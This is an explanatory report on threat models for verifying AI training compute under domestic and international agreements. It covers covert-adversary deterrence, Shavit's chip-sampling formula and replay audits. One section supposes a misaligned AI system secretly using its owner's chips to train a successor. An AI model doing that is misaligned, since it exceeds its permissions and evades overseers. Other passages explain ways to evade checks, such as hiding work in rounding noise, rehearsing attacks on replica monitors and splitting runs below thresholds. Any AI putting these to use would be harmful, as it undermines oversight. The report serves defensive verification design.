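# Threat models for verifying AI training compute: covert, circumventing and mutually distrustful adversaries

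## Who checks whom, and what a threat model states

Compute verification means checking compliance with rules on artificial intelligence (AI) by examining how the chips that run it are used. The largest AI systems need thousands of specialised processors working for months, so an outsider who can establish what those processors did can tell whether their owner complied with a law or treaty. Researchers have published several designs for such checks since 2023, though much of the technology is still unbuilt or untested. Every design relies on assumptions about what a potential cheater wants, what it can reach and what would stop it. A threat model is a written statement of those assumptions, and a scheme that works under one threat model can fail completely under another.

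### What there is to check, and why anyone would want to

AI chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, are processors that perform the arithmetic of AI efficiently. "Compute" is shorthand for both these chips and the work they do. Training creates a model by using the chips to repeatedly adjust billions of numbers called model weights. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model. Inference is the later use of the model, for example to answer a question. Fine-tuning often takes place between training and inference, and is a further, usually shorter round of training that shapes the model's behaviour.

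The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one elementary addition or multiplication. Rules can set thresholds in FLOPs. For example, a 2023 US executive order, since withdrawn, required reports on models whose training took more than 10^26. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 per second, so ten thousand of them at full speed would need about 116 days to reach that threshold. Real clusters run below full speed and would need longer.

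AI is easier to regulate through chips than through its other ingredients, data and algorithms. According to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, this is because chips are physical and countable, they can't be copied like a file, and one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

Domestic regulators have reason to check compliance because a rule that nobody can check mostly restrains the companies that would have obeyed it anyway. China and the European Union already have binding rules on generative AI, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). The problem is sharper between states, because one side's restraint may give the other the lead. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President Vance, who responded to a question about pausing dangerous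 AI development by asking, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?"

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats cooperation between states on AI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would gain from cooperating but each is tempted to defect. Cooperation can survive repeated rounds if each player can see when the other defects, which verification makes possible. Verification also deters violations and lets an honest party prove its honesty. How much verification states demand depends on what they fear. They held back from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades until they had worked out how to verify it. But they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them.

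Beijing announced a US-China dialogue on AI as an outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists verification among the concerns that leave those talks vulnerable. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, describes the modest aim of letting each country pursue shared commitments with greater confidence that the other is upholding them.

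### Why a visit is not enough

An inspector who walks through a data centre can see racks, cables and cooling equipment, but not what the chips are computing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, one of the first detailed proposals in the field, Shavit (2023) points out that training a beneficial model and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Shavit compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges make reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how long they run and how they are configured. AI chips are even more versatile, because they can also be used for work such as climate modelling.

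More information about the building gives an inspector only limited help. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining how it is used. Harack and colleagues report that it is very difficult to classify workloads (the programs running on the chips) reliably, even with substantial data on hardware use and an operator who hides nothing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation, because the operator controls how much energy each operation uses. Testing the company's public chatbot is not enough either, because it misses every model the company keeps for internal use, and a dishonest company might recognise the test and behave well for its duration.

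The Verifier therefore needs evidence about the computations themselves, and for most of it depends on the cooperation of the party under suspicion.

### The Prover and the Verifier

The two parties are called the Prover and the Verifier, terms from computer security. The Prover is the company or state whose use of AI chips is in question and which wants to show that it complies. The Verifier is the regulator, rival state or international body that checks this. Shavit applies the terms in two settings.

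In domestic oversight, a government checks the companies in its territory. It can fine them, prosecute them and require them to keep records, as it already does with financial transactions. In international oversight, other governments or an international body check both a country's companies and its government. This is modeled on arms control. Under the START treaties, Russia let US inspectors examine its missiles at random in exchange for assurance that the United States was observing the same limits. Each state in such an agreement is both Prover and Verifier.

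The opponent is far stronger in the second setting than in the first, though the chips and the rule may be identical. A company that deceives its own regulator acts against its government, but one that deceives a foreign inspectorate may have its government's help or be following its orders. For example, Shavit considers a state that makes several firms each contribute a small share of their chips to one forbidden training run, so that an audit of any single firm finds little.

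Checking normally starts from a declaration. Declared compute consists of the chips and workloads that the Prover has reported to the Verifier, preferably by means that keep the details confidential; everything else is undeclared. Baker and colleagues build their framework on this division and limit it to large-scale activity, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. The Verifier has to establish that the declarations are both correct and complete. Completeness is much harder to establish, because a Prover can open a declared building to inspection but cannot show that no secret one exists. The finite stock of chips helps, because the more chips a Prover accounts for, the fewer remain for hidden use, but the Verifier needs a sound estimate of the total.

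Three tools for testing declarations recur in the published designs:

- A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of a record. The Prover keeps the record and hands over only the fingerprint, which will no longer match if anyone alters the record afterwards.
- A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable, here in order to record commitments to it.
- Re-computation, also called replay, means running a sample of the declared work again to see whether it gives the recorded result.

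Together they let a Verifier ask hard questions about a computation months after it took place, without having watched it or read the data.

### The parts of a threat model

A bank audit illustrates what a threat model has to state. Suppose auditors visit a branch whose manager could be stealing. They check whether every loan in the books is real (correctness) and whether the branch has made any loans that are not in the books (completeness). How they check depends on what they believe about the manager. For example, requiring the cashier to co-sign each payment is a useful safeguard only if the cashier is not the manager's accomplice.

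Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (June 2026) gives an unusually full threat model for AI chips under an agreement between rival states, and it assumes the worst case throughout.

| What the threat model must state | Audit of a bank branch | Rival states and AI chips, after Cankaya |
|---|---|---|
| Who may cheat | The manager, perhaps with a cashier | A government in league with all its domestic companies, on the Prover's side and on the Verifier's |
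| Their aim | To take money | Prover: to break the agreement in secret. Verifier: to steal model weights, code and training data |
| Their resources | Knowledge of the books, a few helpers | The most advanced state hacking capabilities in the world |
| Their access | Keys, ledgers, the vault | The Prover owns and runs the chips. The Verifier has monitoring devices in the building |
| What deters them | Dismissal and prison | The likelihood and the cost of exposure, set against the expected gain |
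| Which devices and records each side trusts | The auditors trust statements that come directly from other banks and distrust the manager's printouts | Each side trusts only digital hardware made at home. Both can accept simple analogue parts that they are able to inspect |

The entries depend on one another. For example, what inspectors must do depends on what a chip's owner is assumed to be able to do. Shavit assumes that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features, so a design that relied on the chip's reports being accurate would be unsafe. Shavit therefore adds physical inspections of a random sample of chips, arguing that most such attacks leave damage an inspector can find.

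Assumptions about trust can matter just as much and are easier to overlook. In the threat model of Kimpson and colleagues, the Prover controls the workload, the number formats, the clocks and the idle states of the machine, and the Verifier has one power meter outside the chips. The model assumes that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work really ran. A power meter cannot confirm the second assumption, as the paper acknowledges, so the paper's limit on hidden computation holds only if some other mechanism confirms it.

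How pessimistic a threat model should be is a matter of judgement. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume harsh conditions, including that developers can train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that future treaties may cover even military and intelligence uses of AI. They reason that a scheme that survives harsh conditions will probably work in milder ones. That is fair, but it omits the drawbacks of guarding against an opponent who does not exist. Doing so adds expense and intrusion, and may lead parties to reject an agreement they would have accepted with a lighter scheme.

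### Three questions about the cheater and the checker

The words "covert", "circumventing" and "mutually distrustful" look like labels for three different opponents. In fact they answer three different questions.

A covert adversary will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant, so the prospect of getting caught deters it. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell introduced the notion in 2007. An example is a bank manager who steals only as long as the books still balance.

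A "circumventing" cheater acts outside what the audit or the rule covers. The manager leaves the audited books alone and lends through an office that the auditors never visit, or arranges the loan so that the rule's wording does not apply to it.

In a mutually distrustful threat model, the checker is also a potential adversary. It may be a competitor that could take confidential information, so the party being checked has legitimate reasons to restrict what the checker can see. Neither side will accept measuring equipment supplied by the other.

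One Prover can fit all three descriptions. For example, a state may fear exposure, train a forbidden model on undeclared chips, and suspect the foreign inspectors of espionage. The first two descriptions tend to go together, because a party that must not be caught will look for the place where detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues therefore rate a whole verification regime by its weakest part. But a Prover can also fit one description without the others. A company may openly exploit a gap in a rule's wording with its lawyers' approval, and two states may distrust each other's devices although neither intends to cheat.

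The literature uses "circumvent" more loosely than this. Shavit uses it for state hackers attacking the monitoring system itself, Baker and colleagues use it for defeating any part of verification, and Harack and colleagues include it in their description of the covert adversary. In these looser senses, forging a chip's activity log and building a secret data centre are both circumvention, although countering the first requires a log that resists forgery and countering the second requires a search for missing chips. The narrower sense is more useful, so this report uses "circumvention" to mean obtaining the forbidden result by a route that the checks, or the wording of the rule, do not cover. "Tampering" means attacking a check that does cover the activity.

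Rahman (2026) studied a clear case of circumvention, in which a developer trains a model across many separate sites, each with less hardware than a proposed reporting threshold. The developer can do this without breaking a seal or falsifying a record, so the remedy is to change which clusters the rule covers. Rahman recommends compulsory registration for clusters that exceed set limits on computing speed, chip memory, or both.

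## The covert adversary: a cheater who must not be caught

Cryptographers devised the covert adversary because neither of their two existing models of an opponent resembled most real cheaters. They were working on secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. For example, two banks could find out which customers have borrowed from both without exchanging customer lists. Each bank needs protection against the other, and how much work that protection takes depends on how badly it expects the other to behave.

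### The definition in cryptography

A semi-honest adversary follows the agreed procedure, called the protocol, but tries to learn extra information from the messages it receives. A malicious adversary may do anything. Protocols that guard only against semi-honest adversaries are efficient, but they are enough only when the parties more or less trust each other. Protocols that guard against malicious adversaries work whatever the adversary does, but in the 2000s they were usually too slow for practical use.

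*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) defines an adversary between the semi-honest and malicious types. A covert adversary may break the protocol in any way but does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell thought this described many companies, politicians and diplomats, who want to avoid the embarrassment of exposure.

The definition measures protection by a deterrence factor ε (epsilon), a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If some strategy lets a party cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties must catch that party with probability at least ε × p. The requirement scales with p because a party may cheat only occasionally. If it cheats in one run out of a hundred, no protocol could catch it in half of all runs, because there is nothing to catch in the other ninety-nine. With ε = 1/2, the definition requires detection in at least one run out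 of two hundred.

Aumann and Lindell's guarantee covers every adversary, including one who is reckless about being caught. They considered limiting the definition of a covert adversary to parties whose messages look the same as an honest party's, but rejected this partly because a party willing to run a one-in-a-million risk of exposure would fall outside the definition, and the protocol would offer no protection against it. The guarantee does not rule out successful cheating, and a cheater who escapes detection may learn all the other side's secrets. It also requires the protocol itself to identify the cheater and never accuse an honest party. Checks on data centres cannot fully meet that last requirement because a hardware fault can look like a violation.

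Aumann and Lindell's two-party protocol saves a great deal of work by settling for a good chance of detecting cheating. One side prepares several scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one to check them, then uses the remaining one. Three copies, with a matching setting elsewhere in the protocol, give a deterrence factor of 1/2, and ten give about 0.9. A comparable protocol against malicious adversaries needed a similar parameter to be at least 680, although researchers conjectured that 160 might be enough. These figures are old and concern cryptographic protocols, but covert-adversary schemes for AI chips are based on the hope of a similar saving.

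### From cryptography to data centres

Shavit brought the idea to AI training in 2023. Because a covert Prover wants to avoid exposure, the Verifier can leave most chips uninspected, as long as it is likely to find at least one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Shavit's worked examples aim for a 90 per cent chance of finding one. The Prover cannot escape by turning inspectors away, because it would no longer appear compliant. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, where refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt.

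*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) assumes a bolder covert adversary than earlier work does. This adversary exploits any gap it finds and complies only where monitoring makes a false claim very likely to be detected. The assumption is safer for a designer because it doesn't rely on the Prover's good intentions.

Cankaya applies the idea to rival states. He argues that defending against state hackers does not require perfect security, where not even one hidden workload is physically possible, because even in the worst case a state that has joined an agreement wants to keep its evasion secret. An openly hostile attacker can keep trying after each failure, so the defender has to stop every attempt, but a covert attacker gives itself away the first time it fails. This shifts the advantage to the defender, who can keep adding methods of detection until an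 attempt is no longer worth the risk.

The argument is attractive because several weak checks can together make detection likely. If three independent checks would each catch a violation half the time, the chance that it passes all three is one in eight, so the probability of detection is 87.5 per cent. A Prover that has to repeat the violation faces the same odds each time.

The argument that imperfect checks are enough rests on four premises. Exposure must seriously harm the Prover. The Verifier must act on a detection in time. Every attempt to cheat must carry some risk of exposure, and the Prover must be unable to practise in private until it can cheat undetected.

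### How much detection is enough

Let q be the detection probability, L what the Prover loses if caught, and G what it gains if not. Compliance counts as zero. A Prover that cheats gains G with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q, so cheating is a bad bet when

qL > (1 − q)G

or, rearranged, when q is greater than G/(L + G). Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for arms control treaties. An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector and the party under inspection each choose the best response to the other.

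Suppose the Prover would lose 40 if exposed and gain 10 if it succeeded, measured in the same units. Then the detection probability q must exceed 10/50, or 0.2, so the Verifier can miss almost four violations out of five and still deter them. If the gain were 1,000, q would have to exceed 1,000/1,040, or about 0.96, and the Verifier would have to miss fewer than one violation in 26. Shavit's 90 per cent would not be enough in that case, because with a loss of 40 it deters only gains below 360.

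Cankaya puts the condition more loosely: cheating is deterred when the likelihood of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If "expected gain" means the gain multiplied by the chance of getting away with it, this is the same inequality. If it means G itself, the condition is stricter, qL > G. This version is correct when a cheater who is caught keeps the gain, because then only the loss is uncertain. Aumann and Lindell distinguish the same two cases in cryptography, noting that robbing a bank is more tempting if those who are caught may keep the money. In one version of their definition, the cheater learns the other parties' secrets even if caught. In a stronger version, a cheater who is caught learns nothing.

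| Gain G | Loss L | Detection needed if a caught cheater loses the gain | Detection needed if a caught cheater keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | above 0.2 | above 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 40 | above about 0.96 | impossible, even with certain detection |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | above about 0.33 | above 0.5 |

Which column applies to AI training depends largely on when the cheating is detected. A Prover caught after the run ends will probably keep the model, because it can hide copies of the weights. Shavit's worked examples aim to detect a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, so they fall under the stricter condition. Shavit adds that the Verifier can catch a run before it finishes by setting a lower threshold and sampling chips on a rolling basis. This takes more inspections, but a Prover caught this way would lose most of what it wanted from the run.

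Deterrence depends on the Prover's own estimate of q, so a Verifier gains little from checks that the Prover doesn't believe in. Avenhaus shows why the Prover may not believe in them. In a version of the game where inspections sometimes raise false alarms, which leave both sides worse off, steady compliance is not a stable outcome. An inspector that expected everyone to comply would rather skip the inspections, and cheating would then be worthwhile. Compliance becomes stable once the inspector credibly commits in advance to a set level of strictness. For AI chips, this favours a published inspection rate that the Verifier maintains even in years when nobody seems to be cheating. Avenhaus also notes that inspectors should put the most effort where a violation would be most profitable. A Prover that would gain only 1 from a violation and lose 40 if caught can be deterred with a detection probability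 of less than 3 per cent.

### When the prize outweighs the penalty

The consequences of being caught depend on who the cheater is. Fines and prosecutions can deter a company, but nobody can impose them on a powerful state, and the embarrassment that Aumann and Lindell had in mind may do little to deter one.

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, examined the possibility that the risk of detection would not deter a state unless it feared consequences that outweighed its gains. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) considered world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. Iklé assessed these responses in an article the following year, which Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After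 Detection—What?"*. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people soon forget violations. Measures that only restored the situation without the agreement would also be weak deterrents, since the cheater might end up no worse off than if it had never signed. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Iklé thought punitive measures more promising, but the injured country would have to spend more on defence and accept a greater risk of military competition.

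This matters for AI agreements because the most obvious penalty for secret training is that the other side resumes its own training. L is then only what the agreement was worth to the cheater. A state that valued the agreement at 5 and the forbidden model at 1,000 would be deterred only if q exceeded 0.995.

The objection becomes more serious if a government believes that one secretly trained model would give it a lasting military or economic lead. G might then exceed any penalty the others could threaten. L might also shrink as G grows, because a state with such a lead could ignore sanctions that would have hurt it before.

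One reply is that Cankaya only requires a verification system to ensure that any evasion is either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. A Prover that can hide only small pieces of work has a small G, even if it wants a large one. Another reply is that the penalty may rise with the stakes, since a rival that is badly frightened by what it discovers will respond more forcefully.

These replies are convincing where the benefits of cheating build up gradually, because the Verifier has time to notice and the rival has time to respond. They are much weaker where the Prover expects a single run to be decisive. A penalty after such a run does little, so the agreement has to rely on stopping the run. That requires detecting it with probability close to 1 well before training ends, which removes much of the efficiency gained by assuming a covert adversary.

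### Slow reactions and open withdrawal

Even a severe penalty won't deter a state if the Verifier is unlikely to impose it. Iklé warned that a state may go ahead with a violation despite a high probability of detection if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Roberts, reviewing the next four decades, found two recurring obstacles to enforcement. The first was that states were indifferent to violations that did not threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. The second was doubt about the evidence. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to convince many of its own allies. A mismatched cryptographic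 fingerprint would probably be even harder to explain to a sceptical ally.

The original cryptographic definition of covert security has a similar problem, because an honest party learns that another has cheated but cannot prove it to outsiders. In *Financially Backed Covert Security*, Faust, Hazay and colleagues describe two improvements. Protocols with public verifiability produce a certificate of cheating that any third party can check. Their own protocols add a deposit, which every party pays in advance and which a judge destroys if that party turns out to have cheated. A domestic regulator could copy this by requiring AI companies to post a bond. Rival states would find it harder, because they would need a judge that both accept and a deposit comparable in size to the gain from cheating.

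Delay also weakens deterrence. In another of Avenhaus's games, the violator's gain grows until the inspector detects the violation, and the violator keeps that gain. If the violator loses 40 when exposed and gains 10 a month from the forbidden work, it breaks even after four months and comes out ahead after that, even though the inspector is certain to detect the violation eventually. If the work continues while governments argue about what the evidence means, those months add to the gain.

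A state can also avoid the problem of detection by leaving the agreement openly. It is then no longer a covert adversary, and no inspection can deter it. The usual reply is that verification is meant to prevent a secret head start, not to keep unwilling members in, and that an open departure at least warns the other members to respond. Aumann and Lindell's protocols similarly allow any party to quit and let the others learn who did.

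For AI, however, the warning may be short. A hundred thousand H100 chips at full speed would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. A state could assemble the chips for permitted work, prepare its code and data, withdraw from the agreement, and finish training before the others had agreed on a response. Roberts describes a similar danger of "break-out" in chemical and biological arms control, where civilian industry gives states much of what they would need. A compulsory notice period helps only if monitoring continues until the period ends. Penalties for leaving have a mixed record. Roberts reports that the US negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions played an important part in changing North Korea's course after it first tried to leave the NPT in the 1990s. But North Korea announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

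A secret cheater can also escape by withdrawing from the agreement. If the Verifier happens to select the one record that would expose a forbidden run, the Prover can leave before handing it over. The Prover has then failed no check, and the Verifier has only the record's fingerprint. Faust and colleagues require their protocols to rule out the equivalent move, in which a cheater learns that it is about to be caught and quits without leaving evidence. An agreement on AI chips could address this by extending Shavit's rule about refusal, so that a Prover that withdraws while a request for records is outstanding counts as having failed the check.

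### Attempts that carry no risk

A covert adversary is at a disadvantage only if each attempt to cheat might expose it. Aumann and Lindell give an example where it wouldn't. A protocol tells a party to send a random bit, but the party always sends 1. An honest party would also send 1 half the time, so nobody can detect the cheating from a single run.

AI computations leave room for something similar. Chips carry out many low-precision calculations in parallel, and rounding differences can make two runs of the same work give slightly different results. A Verifier that re-computes a sample of the work has to tolerate these differences, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* warns that they give a cheater plausible deniability. A Prover could hide information in them, or modify its software and blame the discrepancies on rounding. Statistical tests can limit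 how much information passes this way but cannot stop it entirely. Within that limit q is effectively zero, and no penalty can make up for the lack of detection. The remedy is to make re-computation reproduce the original result bit for bit, so that any difference is suspicious.

Rehearsal is a more general threat. Cankaya acknowledges that a state could build replicas of the monitoring equipment and test attacks on them in secret. Failed tests would have no consequences, and the state would use only the attacks that had proved reliable. A covert attacker would still have to succeed every time, but that requirement would protect the defender much less.

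Cankaya replies that the attacker would still need to defeat every layer of defence at once on every attempt. It would have to find a flaw that open testing had missed in deliberately simple equipment. It would also have to make the equipment produce false records rather than just switch the monitors off, because the Verifier would notice if the fingerprints stopped arriving. Those records would have to be convincing enough to withstand better methods of checking in future.

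This reply depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose that rehearsal reduces the detection rate of each of the three checks from 50 to 10 per cent. If they are independent, together they still catch about 27 per cent of attempts, which is enough to deter a Prover that would gain 10 and lose 40. If one flaw defeats all three together, they catch only 10 per cent and the same Prover will cheat. Monitoring equipment should therefore come from different suppliers and share as little design as possible. It also helps to include checks that depend on random choices the Verifier has not yet made, because a state cannot practise against those even if it has copied a device and studied it for years.

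### An AI system that breaks the rule by itself

All of this assumes that whoever decides to cheat will also suffer the penalty. That may not be true of a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend). Such a system might use its owner's chips for forbidden work, such as training a successor, without the owner's knowledge. Cankaya's threat model does not include this case because it considers only governments and their companies.

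Sanctions and fines would fall on the owner, and would matter to the AI system only to the extent that they interfered with its goals. A system that was due for replacement anyway might have nothing to lose. In that case L is close to zero, and deterrence requires a detection probability close to 1, whatever the gain.

The checks would still work, since a forbidden training run leaves the same traces whoever started it. But while a check that catches half of all violations may deter a cautious government from ever attempting one, it would stop only half the attempts by an AI system that is indifferent to the penalty. The Verifier should therefore not count on deterrence against such a system, and needs a higher detection rate than it would against the owner alone.

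If an AI system starts a training run without orders, the Verifier may get help from the Prover that owns the system. The Prover has every reason to want the run stopped and can read the full records, while the Verifier sees only fingerprints. How much the Prover helps will depend partly on how the agreement assigns blame. If Provers are excused whenever their AI system acted alone, a dishonest Prover will blame the system for runs that the Prover ordered. If Provers face the full penalty even when the system acted alone, an honest Prover that discovers such a run may decide to conceal it. A reasonable compromise is to hold Provers responsible in every case but sharply reduce the penalty for those that report promptly.

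Compute checks also miss harm that a misaligned AI system does during declared work. The system can run as an approved model on declared chips, and every record of that work will match its fingerprint. Detecting this misbehaviour requires testing the model and examining its outputs.

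## Random inspection: how many checks are enough, and what an alarm proves

Once a Verifier has chosen a detection probability, it has to work out how many chips to inspect. Shavit gives a formula for a procedure in which inspectors examine a small random sample of a Prover's chips for traces of forbidden training. By this formula, a few thousand inspections a year can be enough to monitor a hundred thousand chips. But the formula assumes that every inspection gives a clear answer, and real monitoring equipment sometimes raises false alarms.

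### From a chip to a training run

Shavit's procedure begins long before an inspector arrives. A large model does not fit into the memory of one chip, so developers split its weights into pieces (shards) and place one on each chip. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly halts the work, copies the shard to the Prover's own storage, and saves a hash of this snapshot where only the firmware can write. The timing must be random because a Prover that knew the schedule could load harmless weights before each snapshot. Shavit's examples assume that each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average.

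The Verifier then picks chips at random from the list of all chips the Prover owns. Either an inspector goes to the data centre, or the Prover removes sensitive parts such as storage and sends the server to a neutral site. The inspector checks each chip's serial number to make sure it is the right chip and the Prover hasn't secretly sold it. The inspector also reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering with the logging.

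The Verifier can't learn anything about a run from a hash alone, so the Prover has to account for each hash by supplying a training transcript. The transcript contains the run's settings and random seed, the training data in the order the model received it, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved at intervals. Training again with the same settings and data should produce the same shard, and a different run is very unlikely to match it by chance because a shard has millions of values. If the transcript is genuine, the Verifier can use it to work out how much compute and what data the run used, and compare both with the rule. Small, legal runs need transcripts too, because nobody can tell the size of a run from a single shard.

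### Checking the transcript

Repeating a whole training run to check its transcript would take as much compute as the original run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that needs less compute, though its purpose was to let developers prove that a model was their own work. The checker picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats only the training between them, and accepts the transcript if the results are close enough to the recorded ones. The method relies on training being hard to run backwards, so someone who has only the finished model cannot easily invent a training history for it.

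Shavit needs more than this, because a Prover under inspection has the genuine transcript to work from and may be willing to put more resources into a false one than the training took. Shavit calls the harder goal proof-of-training-transcript. The check should take at most time J, and no forgery produced in less than time F should pass it reliably. A good scheme has a small J and a large F.

Dishonest Provers might be able to forge transcripts that pass the existing checks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed resistance to attack and use on the largest models as unsolved problems, and Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, thought that proof-of-learning might be suitable only for low-value tasks. Shavit suggests two safeguards. The Verifier could require the Prover to commit to its settings and data before training starts, when the Prover cannot yet know what weights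 the run will produce or when a chip will take a snapshot. The Verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does when it looks for undeclared nuclear activity.

A checker who replays training normally has to tolerate rounding differences, because chips do not always add numbers in the same order. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a project of the company Gensyn, removes the need for this tolerance by fixing the order of operations throughout training. Gensyn released a language model trained this way, with its data, code and every checkpoint. Anyone can replay a single step on one ordinary machine and should get the same result to the last bit. No single machine could replay the whole run, so Gensyn plans for many independent auditors to certify different steps.

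*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents an audit for fine-tuning that a client pays another company to do. The company seals its records before it learns which steps the auditor will pick, and the auditor replays those steps from the nearest earlier checkpoint. In separate tests, Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. A random audit caught a false report about the size of an update, and checks aimed at the right steps caught other false reports and skipped updates.

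Xia and colleagues also tried to save work by concentrating on steps that looked unusual in the company's own records. In two tests where the company had changed a training setting, this cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent compared with purely random choice. Skipped updates mostly looked normal, and the guided audit took 38 per cent longer to find them. The savings are a best case, because Xia and colleagues knew where the violations were when they set the number of checks. A Verifier facing a deliberate cheater should probably pick most of its checks at random, since the cheater writes the records that would otherwise guide them.

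Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, focus on keeping the developer's overhead low. Their system records a small fingerprint of the weights after every update but replays only occasional updates. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They prove that an honest run always passes and give an upper limit on the chance that a run with a given number of false updates will pass. The fast version depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot imitate or alter it. That assumption may be good enough for the public leaderboard of research results they built, but it would be a poor one to make about a state, for the same reason that Shavit does not trust a chip's security features while the Prover has the chip.

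All these models are small by the standards of the leading companies. A commenter on Cankaya's system overview argued that exact replay would be extremely hard to maintain across a whole fleet, because one unpredictable software component is enough to break it and any update may introduce one. Cankaya answered that common inference software already gives repeatable results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* supports this by showing that a software simulation of the chip can predict its rounding exactly. The commenter conceded the point for inference but not for training. *OPEN-1B* weakens the objection about training, since it is a complete training run that auditors can replay. But Gensyn designed its software for that purpose, and a leading developer would have to rebuild much of its own software or persuade the Verifier to accept approximate matches.

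### Shavit's formula

Suppose that transcripts are reliable. The Verifier then only has to make it likely that the sample includes one chip with an incriminating snapshot. Shavit's equation for the number of chips to inspect is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m/T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the PaLM example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | about 245 |
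| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Size of training run above which the rule applies, in FLOPs | 2.56 × 10^24 |
| a | FLOPs that one chip performs in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 (an H100 at full speed) |
| T | Length of the training run, in days | 365 |
| C | Chips that the Prover owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| T_m | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |
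| e | The mathematical constant, about 2.718 | |

H/(aT) is the smallest number of chips that could perform H operations in T days. For a training run the size of PaLM, a large language model Google announced in 2022, this is about 82 H100s working for a year. Dividing by C gives the chance that a randomly drawn chip took part, here about 1 in 1,200. The term 1 − e^(−f × T_m) is the chance, here 95 per cent, that a chip took at least one snapshot during the monitoring period. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a single inspection succeeds, about 0.00077. The chance that n inspections all fail is (1 − 0.00077)^n, which drops to 10 per cent when n is about 2,980. The final factor, T_m/T, spreads these inspections over the year.

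Shavit's table gives 2,980 inspections a year for PaLM and 100,000 chips. The caption lists T as 30 days, but the printed figures match a run of T = 365 days and a monitoring period of T_m = 30 days.

| Size of forbidden run | FLOPs | H100s needed to finish in a year | Inspections a year if the Prover owns 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
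| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model with 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model with 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are easy to catch because they occupy a large share of the chips. A high detection probability also takes fewer inspections than one might expect. In the PaLM example, raising it from 90 to 99 per cent doubles the number of inspections to about 5,970, and 99.9 per cent takes about 8,950. If deterring a Prover with a great deal to gain requires a probability of 96 per cent, the Verifier would have to make about 4,170 inspections.

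Using fewer chips for longer does not help the Prover much, because each chip then faces more rounds of sampling. Shavit calculates that the chance of escape rises by less than 5 per cent. Shavit assumes that every chip in the forbidden run works at full speed and that splitting the work between chips wastes nothing. Real runs are less efficient and need more chips, which makes them easier to catch.

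### Runs just over the limit, and runs with several owners

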